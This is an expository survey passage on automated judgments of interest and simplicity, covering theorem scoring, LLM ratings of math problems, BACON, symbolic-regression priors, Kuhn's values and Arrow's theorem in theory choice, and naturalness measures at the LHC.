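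The score also has trouble with small differences. Gangloff had a language model write dull variants of 1,467 singled-out theorems, for example by restricting a theorem to a special case or weakening its conclusion, and kept those that an automatic prover could prove. The score then had to pick the original from each group. Features of the surrounding text made this fairly easy, but only because that text was written to lead up to the original. Without those features, the score picked the original in 33% of groups, against 21% for a random choice. This small gain did not carry over to kinds of variant that were left out of the fitting. When special cases were left out and the most revealing features were also removed, the score ranked the original above a special case only 16% of the time.

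This is a serious limitation for a program that generates its own theorems, since it will constantly have to choose between close variants. The program could also exploit the weights by making a proof longer than necessary or taking a detour through another subfield, either of which will raise the score.

Definitions are even harder to score. Mathlib's files also list their main definitions, and weights fitted on theorems barely predicted them (0.522). Features fitted on definitions reached 0.609, the language model 0.549, and measures of later use 0.677. Mathematicians seem to value a definition for what it allows them to prove, which nobody can observe when it is new. Much of what AM, HR and FERMAT do is invent concepts, so the score works worst on the items they most need to judge. Gangloff suggests that a program could keep a new definition provisionally and judge it by the results it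 leads to. AM did something similar when it raised the worth of the primes because of a link to the perfect squares.

### Asking people and models for ratings

Asking people what they find interesting avoids the problem of indirect records. Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Matter of Interest* with 63 crowd workers who had taken some college mathematics. The workers rated problems from American school competitions, and altered versions of them, for interest and difficulty from 0 to 100. Twelve language models rated the same problems.

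The models' average ratings for each problem agreed well with people's, accounting for between 48% and 78% of the variation across problems. When the human participants were randomly split into two halves, one half's averages accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's, so the best models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

Mishra and colleagues also compared the spread of ratings, using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average number of points the ratings in one set would have to move to match those in the other. If three people rate a problem 20, 50 and 80, and a model rates it 50 each time, the averages are identical but the distance is (30 + 0 + 30)/3 = 20 points. The distance between two halves of the human group was 9.5. For single models it ranged from 12.4, for the small model Mistral 7B, to 21.9. Pooling the ratings of four models reduced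 it to 9.07. A program that asks one model what is interesting will therefore usually get a reasonable average but a poor estimate of how much people disagree.

The models' interest ratings also followed difficulty much more closely than people's did. Differences in difficulty accounted for 47% of the variation in interest for a typical person, and for 90% or more for the reasoning models, which write out their thinking before answering. These models' interest ratings may measure something close to difficulty, which would still identify the better problems in a set as long as those are also the harder ones.

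Models had even more trouble matching people's reasons for finding a problem interesting. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, 48 competitors rated how important various qualities, such as a simple and elegant statement, are in making a problem interesting. For every quality, their answers ranged from "not important" to "very important". Most models, asked 50 times each, gave only one or two different answers per quality. The test mainly shows that the models' answers varied less than the competitors' did, and a model might still share the reasons of a particular competitor.

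Mishra and colleagues then had three models write 90 competition problems, removed the invalid ones, and asked 30 new participants to rate the rest. The average ratings were between 59 and 63 for all three models, so people found the problems fairly interesting. But the models could no longer predict which ones people would prefer. The best model's correlation with human ratings was only 0.34, too low to distinguish from zero with so few problems. The best result on the original set, 78% of the variation explained, corresponds to a correlation of about 0.88. The drop may be partly because the original set included the control question "What is 28 + 13?", and it is easier to agree about a set that contains something so obviously dull. The models' problems may also have been too similar in quality for anyone to rank consistently. A program that explores mathematics unaided faces the same difficulty,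 because it has to choose among its own output.

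## Programs that look for simple equations

A program that looks for laws in measurements can check its formulas against the data, but infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points. Scientists usually choose among them by preferring simple formulas. To do the same, a program needs a definition of "simple" or a substitute for one.

### BACON and Kepler's third law

Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and their colleagues wrote the BACON programs from the late 1970s onwards. The programs contained no formula for simplicity. They had a few rules, which Langley, in *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3*, describes as detecting constancies and trends in data and leading the program to define new terms. In simplified form, the rules are:

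1. If a term has the same value in every observation, state this as a law.
2. If two terms plotted against each other form a straight line, state the line as a law.
3. If two terms rise together, define a new term as their ratio.
4. If one term rises while another falls, define a new term as their product.

For example, *Rediscovering Kepler's Third Law* (Wolfram, 2019) lists modern values for each planet's period P and its average distance D from the sun (strictly, half the long axis of its orbit). The first two columns of numbers below give P in years and D in multiples of the Earth's distance, and the other columns are calculated from these.

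| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.607 | 0.622 | 1.000 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.176 | 0.850 | 1.000 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.234 | 1.000 |

Neither a planet's distance from the sun (D) nor its period (P) is constant across the planets, and plotting one against the other does not give a straight line. D and P rise together, so the program defines the ratio D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies it by D to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies these two terms and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet. This is Kepler's third law, which states that the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its distance.

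BACON.3 could also use the laws it had found as data for finding further laws. With a fixed amount of gas at a fixed temperature, pressure times volume is constant. For one mole, a standard unit of quantity, that constant is about 2,271 joules at 0°C and 3,102 at 100°C, and the values at temperatures in between lie on a straight line connecting the two. For two moles, both the slope of the line and its value at 0°C double. Combining these steps gives the ideal gas law, pressure × volume = 8.31 × moles × (temperature + 273).

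The rules therefore favor constants, then straight lines, then products of powers. Nobody has to state that such laws are simple, because the program reaches them first and then stops. A relation such as y = x² + 1 is also fairly simple, but no product of powers of x and y is constant for it, so the rules would find it only if some step happened to produce x² as a term and the program could detect that y is linear in x². In *BACON.5*, Langley (1981) added a preference for symmetry, using a simple kind of analogy to find symmetric laws. In the conservation of momentum, for instance, the mass and speed of one body enter the law in the same way as those of the other.

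The same few rules also found versions of Ohm's law, Coulomb's law and Galileo's laws for the pendulum and constant acceleration, so the programmers had probably not tailored them to one discovery. But famous laws with a simple form are a favourable sample for testing such a program. The programmers also supplied the data and, in effect, the question. By providing a table with one column for distance and one for period, they had already assumed that the two were related and that distances from the sun were the ones that mattered. BACON.3 could detect that a variable was irrelevant and ignore it, which partly answers this objection, but someone still had to list the variables.

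*Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* (1989) gives some idea of how much work remains once the data are in a table. Of 14 people given the task, 4 found Kepler's law and a fifth came very close, using rules of thumb similar to BACON's. Thagard, in *Computerized Creativity*, a favourable review of the book on BACON, put quotation marks around "discover" when he listed the program's laws. Boden counts such results as creative only in the sense that they were new to the program. The objection still partly applies to later programs. According to *Automating the practice of science*, most computational discovery of models is still limited to rediscovering existing knowledge, with possible exceptions in plasma physics and the study of human decisions.

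### The trade-off between error and complexity

Real measurements contain errors, so a program that looks for an exactly constant term may never find one. Symbolic regression instead searches for formulas that fit the data closely without being too complicated. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) recounts that John Koza popularised it in 1992. In the traditional version, the program starts with a population of random formulas and makes new ones by altering them or exchanging parts between them. It keeps those that do best and repeats the process. No known method is guaranteed to find the best formula in a reasonable time.

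A programmer can combine the two aims in one score to minimise:

total = error + λ × complexity

Complexity is usually the number of symbols (variables, numbers and operations) in the formula. The weight λ sets how much extra error is acceptable in exchange for removing one symbol, and the data don't determine it. Many programs therefore put off choosing λ and record the most accurate formula at each level of complexity. They discard any formula if another is at least as simple and more accurate. The remaining formulas make up the trade-off curve, also called the Pareto front.

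The program then looks for an "elbow" in the curve, a point where the error drops sharply for a few extra symbols. PySR, a widely used program by Miles Cranmer, scores each formula against the next simpler one on the curve. If the simpler formula has error e₁ and c₁ symbols, and the more complex one has error e₂ and c₂ symbols, then

score of the more complex formula = (log e₁ − log e₂) / (c₂ − c₁)

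A hanging chain, for example, follows a curve called a catenary, which in suitable units is y = (eˣ + e⁻ˣ)/2. Suppose someone measures the chain's height at many points between x = −1 and x = 1, with random errors of about 0.02. Three formulas that a program might consider would perform roughly as follows.

| Formula | Symbols | Mean squared error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = 1.18 | 1 | 0.0260 | none |
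| y = 1 + 0.54x² | 6 | 0.000435 | 0.82 |
| y = (eˣ + e⁻ˣ)/2 | 8 | 0.000400 | 0.04 |

The elbow is at the second formula, a parabola, but the true curve is a catenary. The two never differ by more than 0.01 over the measured range, so they fit about equally well there. Outside that range they diverge, and at x = 3 the parabola gives 5.9 and the catenary 10.1. Either formula is adequate for describing this chain, but someone who wants to predict the shape of a deeper one needs the program to choose the catenary.

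*Angular Coefficients from Interpretable Machine Learning with Symbolic Regression* (2025) defends this kind of trade-off in particle physics, on the grounds that an overly complex model may obscure the mechanism behind the data. Choosing the formula at the elbow can also give one that is too complex. In *Bayesian symbolic regression*, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2025) generated data whose true formula was the constant 31, using 10, 100 or 1,000 points and four levels of noise. With its default settings, PySR chose a more complicated formula every time. A constant can never be an elbow because it is the simplest possible formula and so sits at the end of the curve, with nothing simpler to compare it with. BACON tested for constants first, so its rules at least allowed for this answer.

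When the true formula was a straight line, PySR found it at low noise but chose needlessly complicated formulas at high noise, even with many data points. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo's own program did much better in both tests. But they ran PySR with its default settings and tested only two very simple relationships, so the results are weak evidence of which program is better on a real problem. The problem with constants is more serious, because it follows from the definition of an elbow.

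### How the choice of language changes the ranking

The catenary needed eight symbols because the language had no symbol for the hyperbolic cosine, which mathematicians write as cosh x. If a programmer adds cosh to the list of operations, the catenary takes two symbols and the parabola still takes six.

| Operations available | Catenary | Parabola | Simpler formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, squaring, exponentials | 8 | 6 | Parabola |
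| The same, plus cosh | 2 | 6 | Catenary |

With cosh available, the parabola drops off the trade-off curve because it is both longer and less accurate than the cosh formula, though the chain and the data are the same. The choice of operations therefore partly determines the answer. Constantin, Bartlett and colleagues (2024) observe in *Statistical Patterns in the Equations of Physics* that physicists tend to give compact symbols to expressions they use often, such as hyperbolic functions. A formula's symbol count thus reflects past habits, even if the programmer meant it as a neutral measure.

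A theorem about description length is sometimes offered as a solution. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin proved versions of it in the 1960s. If K₁(x) and K₂(x) are the description lengths of x in two general-purpose programming languages, then for every x

K₁(x) ≤ K₂(x) + c

where c depends on the two languages but not on x. The reason is that one can always describe x in the first language by writing an interpreter for the second and then adding the shortest description in the second. The constant c is the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction with another constant, so the two lengths can never differ by more than a fixed amount. This is the invariance theorem.

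A constant of a few hundred symbols hardly matters for a description of a million symbols, but for a formula it can matter more than everything else. The theorem guarantees that two languages rank a pair of objects in the same order only when the lengths of the objects' descriptions differ by more than the sum of the two constants. Defining cosh in a language without it takes about ten symbols, and the parabola was shorter by only two. An interpreter for a whole language would be far longer. By Constantin and colleagues' count, 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures contain between 3 and 30 symbols each, and no formula in a standard physics handbook has more than 62. The theorem therefore guarantees almost nothing about the ranking of formulas as short as those physicists use.

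### Priors learned from published equations

In 2020 Roger Guimerà and colleagues introduced the Bayesian machine scientist, which replaces the symbol count with a record of what scientists have written. "Bayesian" means that the program starts with a probability for each formula, called the prior, and updates it as data come in. In the approximation that Guimerà and Sales-Pardo give, it looks for the formula m that minimises

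L(m) = −log P(data | m) + ((k + 1)/2) log N − log p(m)

The first term is the misfit, which is large if the formula makes the data improbable even with its constants set to their best values. In the second term, k is the number of constants the program had to fit and N is the number of data points. The last term is small for formulas with a high prior probability p(m). The sum approximates a description length, which is the amount of information needed to send someone the formula and then whatever it fails to predict. All the terms are in the same unit, so no one has to choose λ.

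Guimerà and Sales-Pardo argue that other ways of choosing a formula give results that are "objectively less parsimonious". That is true only after someone has chosen the prior, p(m), which determines how much information it takes to send each formula. They acknowledge that their prior is in a sense arbitrary, but defend it as explicit and open to inspection. They also point out that leaving out the prior, and so treating every formula as equally probable, amounts to expecting a complicated one, because there are exponentially more long formulas than short ones.

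The prior has the form

p(m) ∝ exp[ −Σ (αₒnₒ + βₒnₒ²) ]

where nₒ is the number of times that operation o appears in the formula, and the sum runs over all operations. The team chose the numbers α and β so that formulas drawn from the prior would use each operation about as often as published ones do, with similar variation. *Incorporating Background Knowledge in Symbolic Regression using a Computer Algebra System* (2023) describes the source as 4,080 expressions from Wikipedia, based on its list of scientific equations named after people. A person can read the finished prior, so the encoding is explicit in form. But it contains no account of what makes an equation simple. It records how often scientists have multiplied, divided and taken logarithms, and whatever reasons they had remain implicit.

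Constantin and colleagues counted 9,449 symbols of 40 kinds in the physics handbook, and using their frequencies changes how the catenary compares with the parabola as a formula for the hanging chain. If all 40 kinds are weighted equally, the catenary, cosh x, has a description length of 7.4 nats (a nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits) and the parabola 22.1. If each symbol instead adds −log of its frequency in the handbook, rare symbols add more. Variables make up 27% of the symbols and multiplication 22%, but cosh only about 0.02%. The catenary's length is then 9.8 nats and the parabola's 13.3, so the catenary's lead falls from almost 15 nats to 3.5. A programmer can no longer make a formula's description short just by inventing a symbol for it, because a symbol that physicists rarely write adds a lot of length. This is an advantage over counting symbols, though the result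 now depends on which books one counts.

Frequencies alone also don't capture how operations fit together. Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2023), in *Priors For Symbolic Regression*, compare sin(x₀) + sin(x₁) with sin(sin(x₀ + x₁)). Both contain two sines, one addition and two variables, but a physicist would be far more likely to expect the first. Bartlett and colleagues therefore estimated how probable each operation is given the operation applied to its result, much as a simple language model predicts a word from the one before it. They trained on 161 scientific equations, 100 of them from Feynman's lectures.

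They tested this prior against a description length that counts symbols, assigning k log n to a formula with k symbols of n different kinds. The programs had to pick the true formula out of all formulas with up to eight symbols, using data with a lot of added noise.

| True formula | Description length from symbol counts | Description length with the learned prior |
|---|---|---|
| √x | Always chosen | Often ranked third |
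| 1.57 + 2.43x | Chosen, given enough data | Chosen only with about 10,000 points |
| −2.13 + 0.13 sin x | Almost always chosen | Almost always chosen |
| 1.3 + 0.13√x | Chosen, given enough data | Never chosen |
| 213.81(1 − e^(−0.547x)) | Needs more data | Chosen with less data |

Counting symbols did better than the learned prior on three formulas, worse on one, and equally well on the other. Both generally did better than PySR's score, which almost always found √x but in many of the other cases did not rank the true formula at all. The learned prior did worse partly because the test formulas differ from its training data. Square roots are rarer in the 161 equations than variables raised to a power, so the prior favoured x to some fitted power over √x. The benchmark formulas come from computer science, and Bartlett and colleagues had no reason to expect them to resemble physics. The prior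 won on the formula that looks most like a scientific law, since many quantities approach a limit in the way it describes.

The prior helped more on a cosmology problem, which was to use observations of 1,590 supernovae to find how the expansion rate of the universe has changed. The variable x is 1 plus the redshift, so it is larger for earlier times, and y is the square of the expansion rate. The standard theory gives y = θ₀ + θ₁x³, where θ₀ and θ₁ are constants to fit. Scoring by the description length based on symbol counts favored y = θ₀xˣ, which has only five symbols of four kinds and so gets a penalty of 5 × log 4, or 6.9 nats. The leading formulas from all the methods fitted the supernovae about equally well, so the penalty on each formula largely determined the ranking.

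Hardly any physical law contains a variable raised to its own power. When Bartlett and colleagues replaced the symbol cost with the learned prior, xˣ disappeared from the top four and the standard formula came fourth. The standard formula was not among the 161 equations, so the program hadn't looked it up. But three formulas still ranked higher, and physicists believe the standard one mainly because it follows from general relativity, which is in neither the prior nor the supernova data. In two further versions of the method, which also changed the treatment of constants, Bartlett and colleagues found the top formula unappealing.

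It is uncertain how much such a prior reflects nature and how much it reflects custom. In the four sets of equations that Constantin and colleagues examined, the frequency of a symbol falls exponentially with its rank. Each symbol is about 72% as common as the one before it in three of the sets, and about 78% in the fourth. They attribute part of the pattern to the need for units to match. One can multiply a mass by an acceleration, but can take the exponential only of a pure number, which limits where exponentials can appear. They also mention familiarity and efficient communication as possible causes. To separate these causes, they propose evolving formulas that are required only to fit physical data, and checking whether the same frequencies appear. They say preliminary experiments support a natural origin, but give no details.

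Their fourth set shows that custom has some effect. It contains 71 proposed expressions for a single quantity in theories of the early universe, written in units where most physical constants equal 1. These units remove many multiplications and divisions without changing the physics. *Bayesian Symbolic Regression with Entropic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes its operator frequencies from this set and applies them to problems that include Feynman's equations. The resulting prior is easy to inspect, but it comes from an unusually specialised and speculative group of formulas.

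One response is to use a separate prior for each field. *Parsing the Language of Expression* (2025) derives priors for physics, chemistry, biology and engineering, and reports that they make the search more accurate. *Incorporating Background Knowledge* replaced the Wikipedia prior with one made for adsorption, the process by which gases stick to surfaces. Narrower priors should suit routine problems better, but they also bias the program more strongly toward the forms that a field already uses. In Boden's terms, they help with exploration but hinder transformation, because they assign a low probability to new kinds of laws.

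Enough data can overcome a prior that favours the wrong formula. In the chain example, each measurement favours the catenary over the parabola by about 0.044 nats on average. A prior that made the parabola 100 times more probable than the catenary would give it an advantage of 4.6 nats, which about 100 measurements would cancel. As the number of measurements grows, the effect of any prior fades unless it gives the true formula a probability of zero.

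Scientists often have less data than that, or noisier data. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo describe a level of noise above which no method can identify the true formula from the data alone. Near that level, several quite different formulas have almost the same description length. They call such a group a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give contradictory accounts of one crime, and say that these sets seem to be normal for real data. They recommend averaging the predictions of many formulas, weighted by probability. This is sensible for prediction, but a scientist who wants a single law to explain something still has to choose one formula, and in these cases the choice depends mostly on the prior.

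### Evidence about what scientists prefer

Bartlett and colleagues assume that people naturally prefer formulas that are simpler or that resemble ones they have met in a similar context. There is little direct evidence that working scientists prefer the formulas these programs choose. *On the definition and importance of interpretability in scientific machine learning* (2025) reviews how researchers in the field use the word "interpretable" and finds that most equate it with having few terms, usually without stating that definition. So when a paper calls its program's formulas interpretable, this may mean only that they are short.

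*Evolving Explanations* (2026) states that even relatively small formulas can be hard to interpret for experts in a subject who lack a strong mathematical background. It proposes adding explanations written by a language model, and checking each one by turning it back into a formula and comparing that with the original. If a formula with few symbols needs an explanation, counting symbols leaves out something that users care about. The catenary is again an example, since cosh x is the shorter formula only for someone who already knows what cosh means.

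Competitions are the closest thing to a test of scientists' judgement. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* cites them as evidence that symbolic regression gives results people can read. In the 2022 competition, a domain expert judged how trustworthy the competing models were for a set of real data. One expert's judgement can show that a formula makes sense to somebody, but not whether scientists in general would choose it over another that fits as well.

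Some recent tools leave the choice to the scientist. *Interactive Symbolic Regression through Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a system in which an expert looks at where a proposed curve misses the data and changes the formula, and the program continues from there. *rEGGression* (2025) notes that showing users the whole trade-off curve lets them choose the balance between accuracy and complexity, but that going through hundreds of formulas is a burden. Its tool lets them search the formulas by size, accuracy or a pattern they expect to see. For example, a physicist studying the chain could ask for every formula that contains an exponential, and reject the parabola without having to write down her reasons.

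## Choosing between theories by stated values

A physicist who rejects a parabola may be unable to write down her reasons, but scientists do have general names for the qualities they want in a theory. The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn (1977), in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, picked out five:

- Accuracy: the theory's consequences agree with existing experiments and observations.
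- Consistency: the theory contradicts neither itself nor other accepted theories.
- Scope: its consequences extend well beyond what its author set out to explain.
- Simplicity: it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise seem unrelated.
- Fruitfulness: it leads to new phenomena, or to unnoticed links between known ones.

Kuhn agreed with the traditional view that scientists share these values and rely on them, but he held that two scientists could apply all five to the same evidence and reasonably choose different theories. A program cannot apply the list until someone decides how to measure each value and what to do when the values conflict.

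### Copernicus and Ptolemy

Kuhn's main example is the choice between Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the sun and planets circle a stationary earth, and Copernicus's, in which the earth and the other planets circle the sun.

| Value | Favoured system | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Neither | Copernicus's system was no more accurate until Kepler revised it, over sixty years after Copernicus's death |
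| Consistency | Ptolemy's | Accepted physics used a stationary earth to explain how stones fall and how water pumps work |
| Simplicity (labour) | Neither | Predicting a planet's position took about as much calculation in both |
| Simplicity (apparatus) | Copernicus's | The broad pattern of the motions needed one circle per planet instead of two |

An instruction to prefer the simpler theory would have to specify which kind of simplicity the program should measure. Professional astronomers calculated positions, so ease of calculation was the more natural measure for them, but the amount of apparatus mattered more to Kepler and Galileo. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, points out that one can always remove such an ambiguity by splitting the value in two, as the table does. The programmer then has one more value to weigh against the others. If the program adds up weights,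 it will choose Copernicus's theory only if apparatus has a larger weight than consistency, and Kuhn's list doesn't determine whether it should.

Even accuracy can favor one theory on some facts and its rival on others. The oxygen theory of combustion accounted for the weights of substances in chemical reactions, which chemists had hardly tried to explain with the older phlogiston theory. But only the phlogiston theory could explain why metals resemble one another more than their ores do. To choose between the theories by accuracy, chemists had to decide which kind of fact mattered more.

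Kuhn advised trusting the collective judgement of trained scientists. This is implicit encoding, because their training passes on an unstated way of weighing the values.

### Values as voters

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining voters' rankings can satisfy four modest conditions. Okasha noticed that the proof doesn't require the voters to be people. If each value ranks the available theories from best to worst, a rule that combines these rankings into one overall ranking has the same form as an election. Arrow's conditions then become:

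1. Unrestricted domain: the rule produces an overall ranking however the values rank the theories.
2. Weak Pareto: if every value ranks one theory above another, the overall ranking does too.
3. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall order of two theories depends only on how the values rank those two, and not on where a third theory stands.
4. Non-dictatorship: no single value always gets its way, whatever the others favour.

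With three or more theories, no rule meets all four conditions. An invented example with theories A, B and C shows how the obvious rules fail.

| Value | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Simplicity | B | C | A |
| Scope | C | A | B |

Suppose the program compares theories two at a time on accuracy, scope and simplicity, and ranks the one that does better on most of these values higher. If theory A beats B on accuracy and scope, B beats C on accuracy and simplicity, and C beats A on simplicity and scope, the rankings form a cycle and no theory is best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes the same pattern for three equal groups of voters.

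A programmer might instead give a theory two points for each first place, one for each second and none for each third. Each theory in the table gets three points, so they all tie. Suppose C is less simple than A, so that simplicity ranks the theories B, A, C. Every value still ranks A and B as it did before, but A now has four points and B has three. This violates independence, because a fact about C has broken the tie between A and B.

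Another option is to rank theories by accuracy and use the other values only to break ties. This satisfies every condition except non-dictatorship, and some empiricists might accept that. But Okasha objects that real data contain errors, so always choosing the closest fit means choosing a curve that bends to follow those errors. The programmer still has to decide whether simplicity or scope should break ties first.

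Kuhn's problem was that there are many acceptable rules for choosing between theories and no neutral way to choose among those rules. If Arrow's theorem applies, the problem is worse, because no rule is acceptable. Arrow's result doesn't hold when there are only two theories, as in most of Kuhn's historical examples, because majority rule then meets all four of his conditions. This is little help in symbolic regression, where a program may compare hundreds of formulas.

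### Giving the program more than rankings

Okasha's preferred solution comes from the economist Amartya Sen. Arrow's rule receives only rankings, which don't show how much better one theory is than another, or whether a gain on one value is large compared with a loss on another. Sen proved that replacing rankings with scores avoids the impossibility only if the scores are to some extent comparable across values.

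Suppose that theory A scores 8 for accuracy and 3 for simplicity, and theory B scores 5 for each.

| Units of simplicity | A: sum | B: sum | A: product | B: product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11 | 10 | 24 | 25 |
| Half as large, so scores double | 14 | 15 | 48 | 50 |

Adding the scores ranks A higher in the first row and B higher in the second, although only the units have changed. A program that adds scores therefore needs an exchange rate between accuracy and simplicity. Multiplying the scores ranks B higher in both rows, because the ranking then depends only on percentage differences. Multiplying requires no exchange rate, but each scale must have a true zero and no negative scores.

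This avoids Arrow's problem but brings back Kuhn's, as Okasha acknowledges. For instance, a programmer could square the accuracy score before multiplying. The units don't affect this rule either, but it ranks A higher, by 192 to 125.

Two established methods show that rules of this kind work in practice. Bayesian inference multiplies a theory's prior probability by the probability of the data if the theory is true. The Akaike criterion takes the logarithm of that second probability and subtracts the number of adjustable constants. Both satisfy weak Pareto, independence and non-dictatorship. Okasha proves for the Bayesian method, and argues for Akaike's, that this is possible only because they use more than rankings. Statisticians have arguments for each method, but the two can favor different theories. The penalty for each extra constant is 1 unit in the Akaike criterion. In the description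 length used by the Bayesian machine scientist, it is half the logarithm of the number of data points, or about 3.5 units for 1,000 points. If another constant improves the fit by 2 units, adding it improves the theory's score under the first method and worsens it under the second, unless the prior makes up the difference.

In *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, Stegenga (2015) objects that such numbers exist for only a small part of science. In the 1940s, biologists debated whether genes consisted of protein or DNA, and neither theory had any constants to count. One can perhaps say that the oxygen theory was more fruitful than the phlogiston theory, but not by how much. In his reply, *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, Okasha (2015) agrees that the escape works only in some cases. But he rejects Stegenga's further claim that two values must share a scale to be compared, because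 percentage comparisons do not need one.

Grades are a compromise between rankings and measurements. In Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, a scientist grades each theory on each value in words such as "Good" or "Fair". A rule called Majority Judgment then compares the theories' middle grades and looks at the grades further out if those are equal. For an astronomer around 1600, Boyer-Kassem suggests these grades:

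| Value | Ptolemy | Copernicus |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Good | Good |
| Consistency | Good | Bad |
| Simplicity | Fair | Very Good |

The middle grade is "Good" for both. Ptolemy wins the tie because his other two grades are closer together, which the rule treats as a sign of agreement. If simplicity counts double, each theory has four grades. The middle two are "Very Good" and "Good" for Copernicus, and "Good" and "Fair" for Ptolemy, so Copernicus wins.

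Infinitely many rules for combining grades meet Boyer-Kassem's first eight conditions, which include versions of most of Arrow's. He singles out Majority Judgment with a ninth, which limits how much an exaggerated or mistaken grade can affect the result when the values conflict. This condition is reasonable, but someone who cares less about such errors could average points instead. The astronomer must also supply the weights, and in this example the weights determine the winner. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* makes a similar proposal. Under either proposal, a program needs someone, or a model of someone, who can grade a theory "Good" for simplicity and mean roughly what "Good" means for accuracy.

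### Values that can rank theories in only one way

Michael Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, attacks Arrow's first condition instead. Ptolemy's system might have fitted the observations better than Copernicus's if the planets had moved differently, but no observation could change the number of circles in either system. Simplicity in this sense can rank a given set of theories in only one way, so there is no point in requiring a rule to handle every ranking.

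Morreau shows how much this matters with a small model in which each theory is a set of possible states of the world. Seven theories can be ranked in 47,293 ways, counting ties. With two values, an unrestricted domain would contain the square of that number, about 2.2 billion combinations of rankings. In the model, the theories have only one simplicity ranking and there are 511 possible bodies of data, so at most 511 combinations can occur.

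Okasha conceded in 2015 that he had overlooked this point. But since the late 1970s researchers had been deriving Arrow's conclusion from weaker assumptions about which rankings are possible, and Okasha did not know whether any of these results covered one fixed value and one variable one. John Weymark gave him a partial answer for two values with no ties. In that case an acceptable rule exists, but among any three theories, there is at least one pair whose ranking is always decided by the same single value.

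To benefit from this, a programmer must know the rival theories in advance and may need a rule that treats particular pairs differently. A general-purpose program usually has to be neutral, meaning it gives the same verdict on any two pairs of theories that have the same pattern of rankings on the values. Morreau proved that the impossibility result applies again to neutral rules if the available theories are varied enough.

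The case of two values, neither of which ranks any theories as tied, shows why. Suppose accuracy ranks three theories A, B, C, from best to worst, while simplicity ranks them B, C, A. The values conflict over A and B in the same way as over A and C, so a neutral rule must treat both conflicts alike. If it always follows one value, that value is a dictator. Otherwise, it must call every such conflict a draw. Then A draws with both B and C, so B and C must draw with each other. But both values rank B above C, so weak Pareto requires the rule to do the same.

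The trade-off curve in symbolic regression illustrates the same limit. The formulas on the curve become more accurate as they become less simple, so accuracy and simplicity rank them in opposite orders. A neutral rule that uses only these rankings can choose one end of the curve or treat all the formulas as tied, but it cannot find an elbow. PySR finds one because it also uses the size of each drop in error.

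### Naturalness at the Large Hadron Collider

Particle physicists turned one of their preferences into a number and used it to form expectations about experiments. They call a theory natural if its predictions do not depend on a delicate cancellation between unrelated quantities. Their main worry was the Higgs boson, whose mass is about 10¹⁷ times smaller than the Planck mass, the scale at which gravity becomes strong for single particles. Heavy undiscovered particles would tend to push the Higgs mass up towards their own, and keeping it low would require enormous contributions to cancel almost exactly. Supersymmetric theories give each known particle a partner, and the contributions of the known particles and their partners largely cancel without any adjustment, as long as the partners are not too heavy.

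In 1988 Riccardo Barbieri and Gian Giudice used a measure of how sensitive such a theory is to its parameters, building on earlier work by John Ellis and colleagues. It concerns the mass of the Z boson, m_Z, which is closely tied to the Higgs and is about 91 GeV, or roughly 97 times the mass of a proton. If the theory's parameters are a₁, a₂ and so on, then

Δ = the largest value of | (aᵢ / m_Z²) × ∂(m_Z²)/∂aᵢ |

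Δ is approximately the percentage by which m_Z², the square of the Z boson's mass, changes when the most influential parameter changes by 1%. In a simplified version of supersymmetry, m_Z² = 2(M² − μ²), where M depends on the masses of the superpartners and μ is a separate mass in the theory. Taking μ² as the parameter gives Δ = 2μ²/m_Z².

| μ | Fall in m_Z² if μ² rises by 0.1% | Δ |
|---|---|---|
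| 200 GeV | 1% | about 10 |
| 1,000 GeV | 24% | about 240 |
| 2,000 GeV | 96% | about 960 |

In the last row, two numbers near 4,000,000 must agree to about one part in a thousand to leave the small difference that experiments observe. Barbieri and Giudice considered a theory natural if Δ was below 10, and used this threshold to derive upper limits on the partners' masses. The limits put most of the partners within reach of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator near Geneva. Many physicists therefore expected the LHC to find them soon after it began taking data in 2010.

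Experiments at the LHC found the Higgs boson in 2012, with a mass of about 125 GeV, but found no partners in the following decade. In the simplest versions of the theory, they excluded partners of the gluon with masses up to about 2,000 GeV and partners of the top quark up to about 1,000 GeV. Many simple models that survived have a Δ in the hundreds or higher.

The measure is completely explicit, so it is easy to see which parts someone chose. Nothing in physics picks out 10 as the limit, and physicists later tolerated higher values. Using μ instead of μ² as the parameter doubles every Δ in the table, much as adding a symbol for cosh changed the length of the catenary's formula. Greg Anderson and Diego Castaño argued in the 1990s that sensitivity isn't the same as fine-tuning. The proton's mass is very sensitive to the strength of the strong nuclear force at high energies, with a Δ of more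 than 40, but physicists consider its small value well explained. Howard Baer and colleagues later argued that the measure exaggerates fine-tuning by treating parameters as independent when a deeper theory might link them. They may well be right, but their argument would be more convincing if they had made it before the simplest natural models failed.

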